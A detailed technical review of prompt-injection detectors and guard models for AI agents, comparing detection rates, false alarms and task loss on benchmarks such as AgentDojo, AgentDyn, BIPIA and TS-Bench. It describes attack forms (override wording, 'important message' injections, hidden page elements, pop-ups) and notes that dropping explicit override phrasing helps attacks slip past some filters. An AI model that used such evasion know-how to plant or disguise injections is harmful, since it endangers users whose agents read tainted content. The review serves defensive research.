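*Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (Mozilla.ai, late 2025) tested several open detectors on BIPIA and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. PIGuard caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables. But the harmless examples were chat prompts from another dataset, and the published precision implies that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of them. The conclusion could mislead a developer, because the test included no clean emails or tables and so didn't measure false alarms on text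 that a tool might return.

Developers can measure false positives on their own application by running the detector on normal tool outputs and counting the tasks it would block. They don't need any attacks for this. The test would rule out detectors that stop most tasks, and Liu's results suggest that the same detectors would cause problems in other agents too.

### The evidence from training data

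PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could search it for text from the benchmarks. The data contained 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including the emails, tables and code answers that surround the attacks. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half in PIGuard's data, and none from the test half.

Liu's main results use only the test half, so PIGuard's 95.1% doesn't come from memorising those exact attacks. But the test material was still very similar to its training data. Both halves have the same origin and go into the same kinds of document, and 31% of BIPIA's clean emails were also in the training data.

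PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts instead of text inside tool outputs. Liu compared attacks that PIGuard had trained on with attacks that were new to it, both planted in τ-bench's product names. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with familiar attacks and 55.8% of those with new ones, so having the attack text in its training data didn't help when the surrounding text changed.

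Only nine of the attacks were new, so this comparison could have missed a modest benefit. Liu also used both of InjecAgent's versions, one with a plain instruction and one with an added override. If PIGuard mostly reacts to the override, it would catch about half of the outputs whether or not it had trained on the instruction that follows. The paper doesn't report separate results for the two versions, which would settle this.

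The Horizon-Labs detector provides the best evidence for Liu's explanation. Its developers trained it partly on injections planted in documents and tool responses. It led on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no exact copies of attack text from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent in the five public datasets that supplied those injections. Liu did not search for paraphrases, so the training data could still contain them.

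Other detectors don't fit this pattern as well. Sheltron was also trained on agent-style inputs but caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo injections. According to Liu, Prompt Guard 2 had no such training, yet it caught more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks. AgentDojo's attacks address the model openly, as direct injections do, which may be why Prompt Guard 2 and Prismor recognise them. This is consistent with the explanation in *Confidently Wrong* that detectors react to attack-like wording. Familiar wording probably helps a detector recognise attacks in an unfamiliar format, and knowing the format probably helps when the wording is less obvious.

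Jacob and colleagues' results also suggest that training data matters more than the type of model. They trained the DeBERTa base model behind both InjecGuard and Protect AI's classifier on their own data. At a 1% FPR on their benchmark, their detector caught 43.2% of injections, compared with 20.4% for InjecGuard and 2.0% for Protect AI's version 2. Their detector had an advantage because its training attacks used the same basic templates as the test, with different phrases.

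Researchers can measure how much familiarity with a dataset inflates scores by leaving that dataset out of training and testing on it. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 datasets totalling about 105,000 texts. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts, so a classifier trained on all of them could score well by recognising which dataset a text came from. Detection was worse on datasets left out of training than on new texts from datasets used in training.

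### Two LLM judges and the attacks they miss

The detectors in the table read a tool output without the user's request. To test whether adding the request would help, Liu used two general models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, as judges. Liu gave each one the request and one tool output, and asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

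| Judge | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

These are detection rates at a 1% false positive rate. Both judges did far better on the agent benchmarks than most of the older classifiers, although neither was trained as a detector. Llama's training data ends six months before AgentDojo came out, so the model can't have memorised the benchmark. Both judges still caught fewer injections than Horizon-Labs on both agent benchmarks, despite having more than 20 times as many parameters.

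Giving a small classifier the user's request didn't work as well. Sheltron has an input slot that can hold the request, although its documentation doesn't describe this use. With the request, Sheltron's AUC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Its false positive rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Adding the request may have made the input unlike anything in Sheltron's training data.

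The low BIPIA scores come partly from the kinds of attack in that benchmark. BIPIA sorts its attacks into five groups by goal, and detectors differ greatly in which groups they miss. Sheltron caught 87% of the instructions that change how the model answers the user's question, for example by reversing the text, but only 16% of those that plant active attacks in code. The Qwen judge caught 1% of the answer-changing instructions and 61% of the active code attacks.

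This is probably partly because the judge's prompt is about actions and tasks that the user didn't request, and an answer written backwards is still an answer to the user's question. Liu tried only one prompt, and a broader one might have caught more of these attacks, perhaps with more false alarms.

Instructions to do an unrelated but harmless task were the hardest to detect. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of them. The first Prompt Guard, whose broad injection label fits these attacks well, came next at 39%, and no other approach caught more than 20%.

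Dropping that label lowered detection on BIPIA as a whole, from 36.0% with Meta's first Prompt Guard to 10.4% with the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2. On AgentDojo, where the attacks are more explicit, detection rose from 9.5% to 69.4%, and the share of harmless outputs flagged fell from 31.9% to 0.6%. For most agents, these gains outweigh the loss on BIPIA.

### Fixed attacks and thresholds set on the test data

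All the attacks come from published benchmarks and none adapts to the detector, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds. The false positive rates don't have this problem because they don't involve an attacker, but they depend on the simulated environments, whose outputs are tidier than many real web pages and database responses.

Liu also chose each 1% threshold using the same harmless texts as the test. A company has to choose its threshold in advance, so its false alarm rate could be higher or its detection rate lower. Jacob and colleagues did the same as Liu and wrote that they should have used separate validation data.

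The AgentDojo threshold depends on very few texts. The test has 585 harmless outputs, 195 for each of three attack wordings, and presumably the same 195 each time. One per cent of 195 is about two, so a couple of unusual outputs can change a detection rate a lot, as the Llama judge's 95% interval of 26.6% to 75.2% shows.

Those 195 outputs may also be too easy. No attack reached them, so the set leaves out clean versions of the 144 outputs where an attacker could write something. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of all 339 clean outputs but only 20.0% of the 195, which implies that it flagged about 42% of the clean versions of the other 144. To keep false alarms at 1% on those outputs, an operator would have to set PIGuard's threshold even higher. This matters much less for Horizon-Labs and Prompt Guard 2, which flagged almost none of the 339.

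### Existing filters on web pages

For an agent that browses, a web page is also a tool result, usually longer and messier than a database record. Three studies tested Prompt Guard 2 86M on some of the same published web attacks. *WAInjectBench* (Yinuo Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on individual pieces of text, such as a comment or a button label. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) and *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which share several authors, tested detectors on whole pages.

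The table gives the share of attacks that Prompt Guard 2 caught.

| Attack | *WAInjectBench* | *WebAgentGuard* | *WARD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements that collect personal details (EIA) | 100% with an explicit instruction, 0% without | 92.8% | 0.9% |
| Pop-ups that the agent should click | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Pop-ups, emails and messages adapted to the page (VPI) | 0% | 0% | 7.5% |
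| Posts on forums and code-hosting sites (WASP) | 0% | Not tested | 0% |
| The study's own test pages | Not applicable | 2.6% | 9.4% |

In *WAInjectBench*, Prompt Guard 2 caught fewer than one in ten attacks in every test except EIA, far below the 69.4% it caught on AgentDojo. It caught 9.3% of the 991 malicious texts overall, and about 3% when the explicit EIA texts are excluded. It flagged only 0.4% of harmless texts.

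The two whole-page studies disagree sharply on EIA. One possible cause is that one study split long pages into segments while the other cut them off at Prompt Guard 2's 512-token limit.

The first Prompt Guard caught more of the attacks on WebAgentGuard's test pages, but mainly because it flagged most pages. It detected 93.4% of the attacked pages, and its precision of 53.6% implies that it also flagged about 81% of the clean ones.

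### Web attacks without an instruction

Some of the attacks in *WAInjectBench* don't tell the agent to do anything. One gives a false price in the description of a product image, and another labels a form field as the right place for an address. Liu and colleagues had two people mark which texts contained explicit instructions. No text detector caught more than about 8% of the texts without any.

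The best individual text detector was PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4o whether a text contains a malicious instruction. It caught 96% of the explicit instructions in VPI's web text and 61% of the malicious posts, with an average FPR of 0.1%. It caught only 0.9% of the pop-ups, even though they contain an instruction, perhaps because telling someone to click a button is normal on a web page. When GPT-4o received screenshots instead, it flagged 75% of the pages with pop-ups, presumably because the pop-up's size and position were more suspicious than its wording.

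Liu and colleagues also rewrote the malicious posts by hand to remove explicit instructions while keeping their purpose. PromptArmor's detection rate fell to 36%, from an original rate that the paper gives as 61% in one place and 70% in another.

Training on web attacks helped mainly against the type of attack used for training. A simple classifier that Liu and colleagues trained on the malicious posts caught 90% of other posts of the same type and none of the other attacks. This supports Zhuowen Liu's point about familiar inputs, but it suggests that training on web pages in general may not be enough, because the attacks on them vary so much.

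### Filters trained for web pages

*WebAgentGuard* trained two models on web pages generated by GPT-5, half of them with an instruction planted at a random position. The models take the user's request, a screenshot and the page's text as input, and reason about them before giving a verdict. On new pages from the same generator, the larger model caught 98.4% of attacks and raised no false alarms. On pop-ups added to popular websites, it caught 90.2%, with an FPR that works out to about 8%.

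The guard adds little or no delay because it runs at the same time as the agent and takes about 3.2 seconds, while the agents took 5.4 to 7.7 seconds to choose an action. If it flags a page, the agent must get the user's approval before it acts, or the task ends.

Chen and colleagues also tested the guard with running agents. An agent based on Gemini 2.0 Pro followed 84% to 97% of VPI attacks on three imitation websites. With the larger guard, none of the attacks succeeded, even though the guard detected only 87.6% of individual VPI pages. This may be because an attack often needs several steps, which gives the guard several chances to catch it. The agents in this test are old, though, and some current models would resist more of the attacks without a guard.

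False alarms also add up across the parts of a web page. In *WAInjectBench*, a combination of five text detectors, which flagged a text if any one of them did, wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and posts. Pages in that part of the collection had an average of 6.7 of these texts. If errors on different texts are independent, the combination would flag about 15.5% of harmless pages.

Current frontier models also raise many false alarms on web pages when researchers use them as judges. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the search company Perplexity and Purdue University collected 38,675 pairs of pages for their study *BrowseSafe++*. The pages in each pair differ only in whether they contain an injection, and most of the injections came from live websites. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages, depending on the page format, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4% to 5%. But Astra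 also caught more attacks, about 97% of those in HTML pages compared with about 80% for Opus 5.5, calculated from the published accuracy.

Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 67% to 71% of the clean pages. Developers who follow Anthropic's advice to screen tool outputs with a small Claude model may therefore get many false alarms, although the rate depends heavily on the prompt and the pages. The same model flagged only about one in six of the clean pages among *WARD*'s test pages.

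*BrowseSafe++* trained a much smaller detector, with 0.8 billion parameters, on pairs from its collection. Training penalised the detector for misclassifying either page in a pair and for failing to score the attacked page clearly higher than its clean copy. The two pages are otherwise identical, so the detector can't succeed by recognising the topic or the website. On HTML pages, it caught about 98% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages. On the same pages in Markdown, a simpler text format, it caught about 94% and wrongly flagged 7.4%, even though it was trained on both formats.

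These are good results, but the test pages came from the same collection as the training pages. The collection also favours attacks that models can recognise. A classifier or a list of suspicious phrases first selected the live pages, and a page was kept only if at least four of six votes from three frontier models identified an injection. This filtering would often have excluded attacks that look like ordinary page content.

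## Filters inside running agents: AgentDojo and AgentDyn

Researchers run a complete agent with and without a filter to measure how many successful attacks the filter prevents and how many of the user's tasks it makes the agent fail. Detection rates measure neither. An ASR of 4% with a filter is a large improvement if the model obeys 40% of the same attacks without it, but a small one if the model obeys only 5%.

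### What the agent receives after an alarm

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setup, taken from Li and colleagues' work on AgentDyn. After each tool call, the software passes the new result to Prompt Guard 2 without the rest of the conversation. If the classifier's score for harmless text is at least 0.5, the agent receives the result unchanged. Otherwise the software replaces the whole result with a one-line notice that it omitted data because of a detected injection. The agent can then try another tool, guess the missing information or give up.

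Even when a filter correctly flags an attack, the text it deletes often includes something the user wanted. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* points out that AgentDojo puts its attacks inside realistic content, such as the body of an email, instead of appending them to a tool's response.

AgentDojo's own filter, from 2024, ends the whole task at the first alarm, which is a harsher response than withholding a single result. Debenedetti and colleagues described their attacks and defences as relatively simple and expected better ones to follow. The later studies below used AgentDojo's important-message attack on other models, and AgentDyn also used new tasks.

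These studies also define utility under attack more loosely than AgentDojo originally did. They count a case as a success whenever the agent finishes the user's task, even if it also does what the attacker wanted.

### Three attacks on gpt-oss-120b

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) tested several defences on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, including Protect AI's DeBERTa classifier. The first model in the results is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

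| Attack | User's tasks completed, no filter | With filter | ASR, no filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.86% | 39.18% | – | – |
| Plain to-do note | 64.49% | 41.94% | 2.21% | 0.53% |
| Open override | 63.22% | 23.81% | 3.06% | 0.11% |
| Important message | 56.27% | 31.40% | 26.45% | 4.11% |

Against the important-message attack, the filter cut the attack success rate from 26.45% to 4.11%, a reduction of 84%. With no attack, the agent completed 60 of the 97 tasks without the filter but only 38 with it, a drop of more than a third.

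The percentages for the attacked runs fit a test of 949 cases. If there were 949 cases, the filter reduced successful important-message attacks by 212, from 251 to 39, but it also reduced completed user tasks by 236, from 534 to 298.

The trade-off is much worse for the override attack. The model already ignored almost all of these attacks, so the filter prevented only 28 successes, while completed tasks fell by 374. Presumably the filter detected the familiar override wording more often and so withheld more results. The filter would probably score best on this attack in a test of detection alone, although blocking the attack did the least good relative to the harm.

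The other two models had similar results. With the filter, the ASR of the important-message attack fell from 22% to 5% on Llama 3.1 70B and from 30% to 6% on Qwen3 32B. When there was no attack, the three models completed 48 to 81 tasks without the filter but only 33 to 38 with it. A more capable agent therefore helped little, because the filter withheld results that any agent would need. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports that the same classifier flagged at least one harmless output in 69.1% of AgentDojo tasks, which would leave 30 tasks without a false alarm. The agents completed slightly more than that, so they must sometimes have finished a task despite a false alarm.

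The tradeoff gets far worse when attacks are rare. Suppose gpt-oss-120b handles 10,000 similar tasks and 100 of them contain an important-message attack. At the measured rates, the filter would prevent about 22 successful attacks, but the model would complete about 2,270 fewer tasks. Nearly all of those lost tasks would contain no attack.

### Helpful instructions in AgentDyn

AgentDojo is fairly easy for a filter because its harmless tool results contain few instructions. In AgentDyn, every task requires the agent to follow at least one instruction in a harmless tool result. For example, a bank's website responds to a large payment by asking for a one-time password, which it has just emailed to the user. A code-hosting service rejects an upload with a message to download the latest version first.

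Some of the legitimate instructions look like fraud. In one email, a friend asks the user to buy her a light bulb and gives the username and password of her own shopping account to pay for it. A filter that reads only the text would have great difficulty telling this email from an attack.

Li and colleagues argue that the position of an instruction is useful evidence, since the official part of a page deserves more trust than a customer's review. On AgentDyn's web pages, they therefore let attackers write only in places such as an advertising banner, whereas AgentDojo inserts an attack directly into the main text of a personal website. But the three filters they tested give one verdict for the whole tool result, so none of them can accept one part of a page and reject another.

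Li and colleagues tested ten defences, including the three filters, on AgentDyn's 60 open-ended tasks and 560 attack cases, using the important-message wording. They ran 12 models, and the table gives the results for GPT-4o and the simple average of the published figures for all 12.

| Agent | Filter | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
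| GPT-4o | Protect AI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Average of 12 models | None | 46.9% | 41.7% | 18.7% |
| Average of 12 models | Protect AI | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Average of 12 models | PIGuard | 10.1% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Average of 12 models | Prompt Guard 2 | 43.1% | 20.3% | 13.1% |

Protect AI's classifier and PIGuard had very low attack success rates, but mostly because the agents could do almost nothing. GPT-4o completed no tasks with Protect AI's classifier. With CaMeL, a defence that turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside text, every attack failed on every model, but no model completed any tasks.

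Prompt Guard 2 causes few false alarms because it looks only for explicit attempts to override instructions. GPT-4o completed four more tasks with it than without it, which is probably variation between runs. Under attack, averaged over the 12 models, it prevented only 30% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while the share of user tasks completed fell by half.

With GPT-4o mini on AgentDyn's GitHub tasks, Prompt Guard 2 reduced the ASR from 41% to zero, but task completion fell from 46% to 4% because the filter also removed information the agent needed. On the daily-life tasks, the filter missed the attacks and left both rates nearly unchanged, with an ASR of 80% and task completion of about 25%.

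A filter adds almost no protection when the model already resists the attack. About five of the 560 attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a filter, and four succeeded with Prompt Guard 2. With the filter, the model completed 239 tasks instead of 399.

Two features of the test probably make the filter look worse than it would in a product. Newer models may have been trained on this attack wording, so they may not resist other attacks as well. Li and colleagues also instructed the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation. An agent in a product could tell the user that the filter had withheld an email and ask what to do.

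### Prompt Guard 2 with newer models

Dhouib and colleagues repeated the Prompt Guard 2 test in October 2026 on three newer open models. Their paper is mainly about RAISED, a method for training models to resist injections, which they compare with the filter and other alternatives. The last column shows the fall in utility under attack divided by the fall in ASR, or the number of user tasks lost for each attack prevented.

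| Model and benchmark | Benign utility, without → with filter | Utility under attack | ASR | Tasks lost per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, AgentDojo | 84.5% → 84.5% | 64.0% → 42.9% | 39.5% → 16.1% | 0.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, AgentDojo | 48.5% → 49.5% | 39.9% → 35.2% | 11.7% → 5.7% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AgentDojo | 88.7% → 88.7% | 80.0% → 58.6% | 5.8% → 2.7% | 7 |
| Gemma-4-12B, AgentDyn | 61.7% → 60.0% | 55.5% → 34.1% | 53.4% → 37.9% | 1.4 |
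| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, AgentDyn | 25.0% → 25.0% | 19.6% → 15.7% | 17.6% → 12.8% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AgentDyn | 66.7% → 66.7% | 64.8% → 47.7% | 4.2% → 3.3% | 19 |

Prompt Guard 2 prevented a similar proportion of otherwise successful attacks on each model, between 51% and 59% on AgentDojo and between 21% and 29% on AgentDyn. The absolute reduction in ASR varied much more because the models had such different ASRs without the filter. On AgentDojo, the filter lowered user task completion by about 21 points for both Gemma and Qwen, but it lowered ASR by 23 points for Gemma and only 3 for Qwen.

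The AgentDojo results agree well with Meta's own replay test, in which the filter prevented 57% of the attacks that succeeded without it, with almost no loss of benign utility. But Meta counted lost tasks only in conversations without an attack, so its test missed this filter's main drawback, which is the tasks lost when there is an attack.

Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much worse a successful attack is than a failed task. For Qwen on AgentDojo, it is worth using if a successful attack does more than seven times the damage of a failed task. An agent that can send money would easily meet that condition, since users can usually retry a failed task but may never recover a payment. An agent that only summarises news might not meet it. Prompt Guard 2 had almost no effect on unattacked tasks in these tests, so the ratio stays about the same even if attacks are rare. The AgentDyn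 figure of 19 is less certain because it depends on an ASR difference of less than one percentage point.

The same study shows that Prompt Guard 2 recognises an added override much more reliably than the injected instructions themselves. On Nemotron, the filter reduced the ASR for InjecAgent's instructions from 33.7% to 0.2% when they included the override, but only from 26.7% to 24.7% when they didn't. An attacker facing this filter would do better to leave out the override, even though it made the attack more effective against the unprotected model.

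For Qwen, a change to the prompt worked better than the filter. Dhouib and colleagues used spotlighting, which puts special delimiters around each tool result and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. Qwen's ASR on AgentDojo fell from 5.8% to 0.9%, and its utility under attack rose from 80.0% to 85.4%. On Gemma, however, spotlighting increased the ASR from 39.5% to 43.9%. Dhouib and colleagues tested only attacks chosen in advance, and attackers who revise their wording may do better against all of these defences.

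### Lost text that the attack success rate hides

Utility scores record failed tasks, but *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied a loss that both utility and attack scores can miss. Suppose a user wants some product reviews translated into Spanish, and one review contains a command to ignore the others and call the product terrible. The model can obey the command, translate it along with everything else, or leave it out. An attack benchmark counts the last two as equally safe, although leaving the command out makes the translation incomplete. The user may not notice, because the rest of the translation is fluent.

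SecFid measures security, the share of cases in which the model doesn't execute the planted instruction, and fidelity, the share in which it keeps the planted text as part of the data. To tell the outcomes apart, Hermon and colleagues wrote instructions that contain something the task needs. In one example, the user asks for a list of the universities in a document, and the planted text asks which state Stanford University is in. If "California" appears in the answer, the model obeyed the planted text. If Stanford appears in the list, the model treated the text as data. If neither appears, the model ignored it.

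Across 1,168 examples and 48 configurations of models and defences, no configuration did well on both fidelity and security. Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.5% on fidelity but only 47.8% on security. With SecAlign training, its security rose to 99.3% and its fidelity fell to 71.0%. In 252 further scenarios with agents, security ranged from 94% to 100% and fidelity from 32% to 73%.

Two defences that both have a security of 98% to 99% on the full benchmark can also handle planted text very differently. Hermon and colleagues took the 574 examples in which the smaller Llama 3.1 8B had obeyed the planted text. After SecAlign training, the model correctly treated the text as data in 54% of them and dropped it in 37%. With a defence that adds specially trained tokens to the input, it correctly treated the text as data in 27% and dropped it in 60%.

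The defences named in this work change the model or its input rather than acting as separate filters. The problem should be worse for a filter that withholds whole results, because nothing in a flagged result reaches the model. If such a filter flagged 60% of the SecFid texts and Llama 3.3 70B handled the rest as well as before, fidelity would fall from 96.5% to about 39%. More training can improve a model's balance between fidelity and security, but a filter that can only pass or withhold a result has no equivalent option. On an editing task that Hermon and colleagues kept out of training, a version of SecAlign trained to preserve planted text as data raised fidelity from 46.5% to 83.2% and kept security above 99%.

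*The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a note accompanying the researchers' paper, compares a translation service, which should keep the sentence about the terrible product, with an agent that moves money, which might reasonably drop it. The researchers don't claim that preserving text is always better. Deciding whether to keep a passage requires the same judgement as the one about lost tasks. A single filter setting will probably be wrong for at least one of these two applications.

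### Removing a passage instead of the whole result

If filters hurt agents' performance mainly by discarding useful text, the obvious remedy is to remove only the suspicious passage. Yu and colleagues developed two methods that do roughly this, both using a general language model instead of a trained classifier.

The first, CheckTool, gives the tool result to the model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool in response. If it doesn't, the result goes to the agent unchanged. If it does, the software sends the result back to the model with the name of the tool and an instruction to remove the words that triggered the call. The developer can also have CheckTool reject the whole result.

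The second method, ParseData, extracts expected data instead of looking for attacks. Before a tool runs, the model specifies what data the tool should return, in what format and within what limits, such as an email address or an age between 0 and 120. The model then extracts only that data from the result, and the software discards everything else.

The table compares them with Protect AI's classifier on gpt-oss-120b. The last two columns are for the important-message attack.

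| Defence | What it removes | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 61.86% | 56.27% | 26.45% |
| Protect AI's classifier | The flagged result | 39.18% | 31.40% | 4.11% |
| CheckTool | Passages that trigger a tool call | 53.61% | 53.32% | 2.42% |
| ParseData | Everything except the expected data | 54.64% | 54.27% | 4.53% |
| ParseData, then CheckTool | Both | 48.45% | 52.37% | 0.53% |

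ParseData and Protect AI's classifier let through nearly the same share of attacks, but the agent completed 54% of its tasks under attack with ParseData and 31% with the classifier. CheckTool did better than the classifier on all three measures. These results give some support to partial removal, but they don't isolate its effect, because the methods also detect attacks differently. Protect AI's classifier has an unusually high false-positive rate on AgentDojo, so some of the difference would remain even if CheckTool discarded whole results. Testing partial removal on its own would require using the same detector throughout and changing only what happens after it flags an attack.

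How well partial removal works also depends on the model doing it. On Qwen3 32B, CheckTool reduced the number of unattacked tasks completed from 81 to 41, about as bad as the classifier. Yu and colleagues found that this model often misclassified ordinary data as a trigger and removed information the task needed. ParseData reduced the number only to 62.

AgentDyn would be a harder test for CheckTool. A message telling the agent to fetch a one-time password is supposed to trigger a tool call, so CheckTool might well remove it. ParseData would need to allow for the message before the agent had any reason to expect it. Neither method would necessarily stop an attacker who supplies a false answer in the right format, such as their own email address in place of a doctor's. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that AgentDojo mostly tests for unauthorised tool calls.

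A cut within a result can also be harder to notice than a missing result. The agent sees the standard notice when a whole result is withheld, but an email with one sentence removed may look complete. Developers could reduce this risk by marking where text was removed. They already have to split long texts into segments for a classifier such as Prompt Guard 2, so they could also withhold only the segment that raised the alarm. A single alarm on a web page of ten segments would then remove only a tenth of the page.

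A filter can instead leave the tool result unchanged and check the agent's next action. *StepGuard* tests this approach on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The agent keeps the whole email, including the injected instruction, so protection depends entirely on recognising a harmful action in time.

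## Filters that also read the user's request

*StepGuard* judges an agent's next action using the whole conversation, including the user's request. Most filters tested so far received only a piece of text. The extra context matters most for tool results.

### One email and two requests

Suppose an email ends with "Please send the report to Anna." If the user told the agent to read the email and follow its instructions, sending the report completes the task. But if the user only asked for a summary of the day's messages, sending the report gives a file to someone they never mentioned.

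A text-only filter receives the same words both times, so it gives both emails the same score, say 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 passes both, and the second agent may send the report. A threshold of 0.3 blocks both, and the first user's task fails. For this sentence, the true-positive rate equals the false-positive rate at every threshold. A filter that also receives the request can tell the two emails apart, because a summary doesn't require sending anything.

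This helps explain why filters do worse on tool results than on user messages. A user message sets the task, so a filter can often judge it alone, but the meaning of a tool result depends on a message in another channel.

The request isn't always enough to judge an action, though. It's unclear whether "Deal with my inbox" covers sending the report. If the user did ask the agent to send it, an attacker could plant a false address for Anna, and the action would still match the request.

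Some of the filters described earlier use the user's request. Zhuowen Liu's two LLM judges received it with each tool output, and LlamaFirewall's alignment check and OpenAI's tool-call check compare the agent's actions with it.

### Guard models on TS-Bench

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) introduced TS-Bench, which tests whether a filter can judge a single tool call before it runs. They recorded agents working on tasks from existing benchmarks and labelled each proposed call safe, controversial or unsafe. The filter receives the user's request, the tool descriptions, everything the agent has done and read so far, and the proposed call.

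The test cases come from three sources:

- AgentHarm, a collection of harmful and harmless requests to agents, supplies 731 cases. They contain no injections, so any harm starts with the user.
- AgentDojo supplies 1,220 cases with injections in tool results. The harmful calls use ordinary tools, such as one for sending email.
- Agent Security Bench supplies 5,237 cases, with attacks in either user messages or tool results. About half of the attackers' tools have names and descriptions that reveal their purpose.

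Mou and colleagues compared eight guard models (LLMs used as filters), including their own 7-billion-parameter model, TS-Guard. TS-Guard checks whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed tool call is connected to an injected instruction, and whether the call is safe. During training, each correct answer contributes a third of the reward.

The table shows five of the models on the AgentHarm cases (harmful requests) and the AgentDojo cases (injections), with controversial calls counted as unsafe. Recall is the true-positive rate. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged calls that are unsafe. The last column follows from the published scores and case counts. The first two rows give calculated scores for an imaginary filter that flags every call.

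| Guard model | Source of harm | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | Harmless calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | User's request | 71.8% | 83.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Flags everything | Injection | 28.9% | 44.8% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | User's request | 75.2% | 84.8% | 96.2% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | Injection | 55.7% | 56.6% | 100% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 3 | User's request | 81.5% | 86.4% | 81.3% | 18% |
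| Llama Guard 3 | Injection | 74.8% | 33.3% | 21.9% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | User's request | 80.6% | 86.3% | 85.0% | 31% |
| Qwen3Guard | Injection | 70.6% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 1% |
| ShieldAgent | User's request | 71.1% | 82.6% | 95.6% | 91% |
| ShieldAgent | Injection | 60.9% | 58.9% | 97.2% | 54% |
| TS-Guard | User's request | 84.8% | 90.2% | 97.0% | 46% |
| TS-Guard | Injection | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.5% | 7% |

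Mou and colleagues conclude that most guard models handle malicious user requests well but do much worse when the harmful tool call comes from an injection. This is clearly true of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which were trained to recognise harmful content. Both received the user's request, but that wasn't enough, because emailing a file isn't a harmful topic and they weren't trained to compare an action with a task.

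GPT-4o caught every harmful call, so its lower F1 on injections has a different cause. F1 depends on the share of unsafe cases, which is 72% in AgentHarm and 29% in AgentDojo. GPT-4o's F1 of 84.8% on malicious requests is barely higher than the score from flagging everything. Its recall exceeded its false-positive rate by 18 points on malicious requests and 38 on injections, so by this measure it was better at judging injections. ShieldAgent, a guard built for agents, was also better at judging injections by this measure.

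On the cases from Agent Security Bench, GPT-4o had a recall of 60.1% and an F1 of 63.0%, while TS-Guard had 93.9% and 94.8%. Mou and colleagues think that most guards have trouble inferring from a tool's description that the tool is harmful. TS-Guard had trained on three other scenarios from the same benchmark, so its result on AgentDojo, which it hadn't trained on, is better evidence that it generalises.

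*StepGuard* retested many of these guards and added newer general models. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 90.3% on the AgentDojo cases but 76.4% on the AgentHarm cases, the reverse of the pattern Mou and colleagues describe. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters scored 91.3% and 77.5% on the same two sets. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard still failed on injections, with 26.1% and 0%.

One likely reason for the reversal is that a capable model can compare an injected action with the user's request. When the user is malicious, the action matches the request, so the guard has to classify the request itself as harmful or harmless. Judging by the published scores, the retest seems to have left out the controversial AgentHarm cases. If it did, GPT-5.4 flagged about 63% of the harmless calls from AgentHarm, compared with about 8% of those from AgentDojo.

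### Harmless calls after an injection

A guard that reads the whole conversation can also make the opposite error and block an agent that has already resisted the attack. For example, the agent might read the email about Anna, ignore the injected instruction, and open the user's calendar to finish the summary. The instruction is still in the conversation, so a guard that reacts to its presence will block the calendar call.

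Mou and colleagues found many such errors in the AgentDojo cases, where GPT-4o flagged 62% of the harmless calls. They attribute these errors to the injections. But GPT-4o and ShieldAgent flagged even more of the harmless calls from AgentHarm, which contain no injections, so part of the problem may be that these models flag calls too readily in general. Separating the two causes would require testing the same harmless call with and without an injection earlier in the conversation.

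GPT-4o could also give a call a middle rating, between safe and unsafe. When Mou and colleagues counted that rating as safe, GPT-4o's recall on the AgentDojo cases was still 99.2%, and the share of harmless calls it flagged fell from 62% to about 21%. Its F1 rose to 79.1%, above TS-Guard's 68.3% under the same rule. An operator who blocked only the calls GPT-4o rated clearly unsafe would therefore have had far fewer false alarms.

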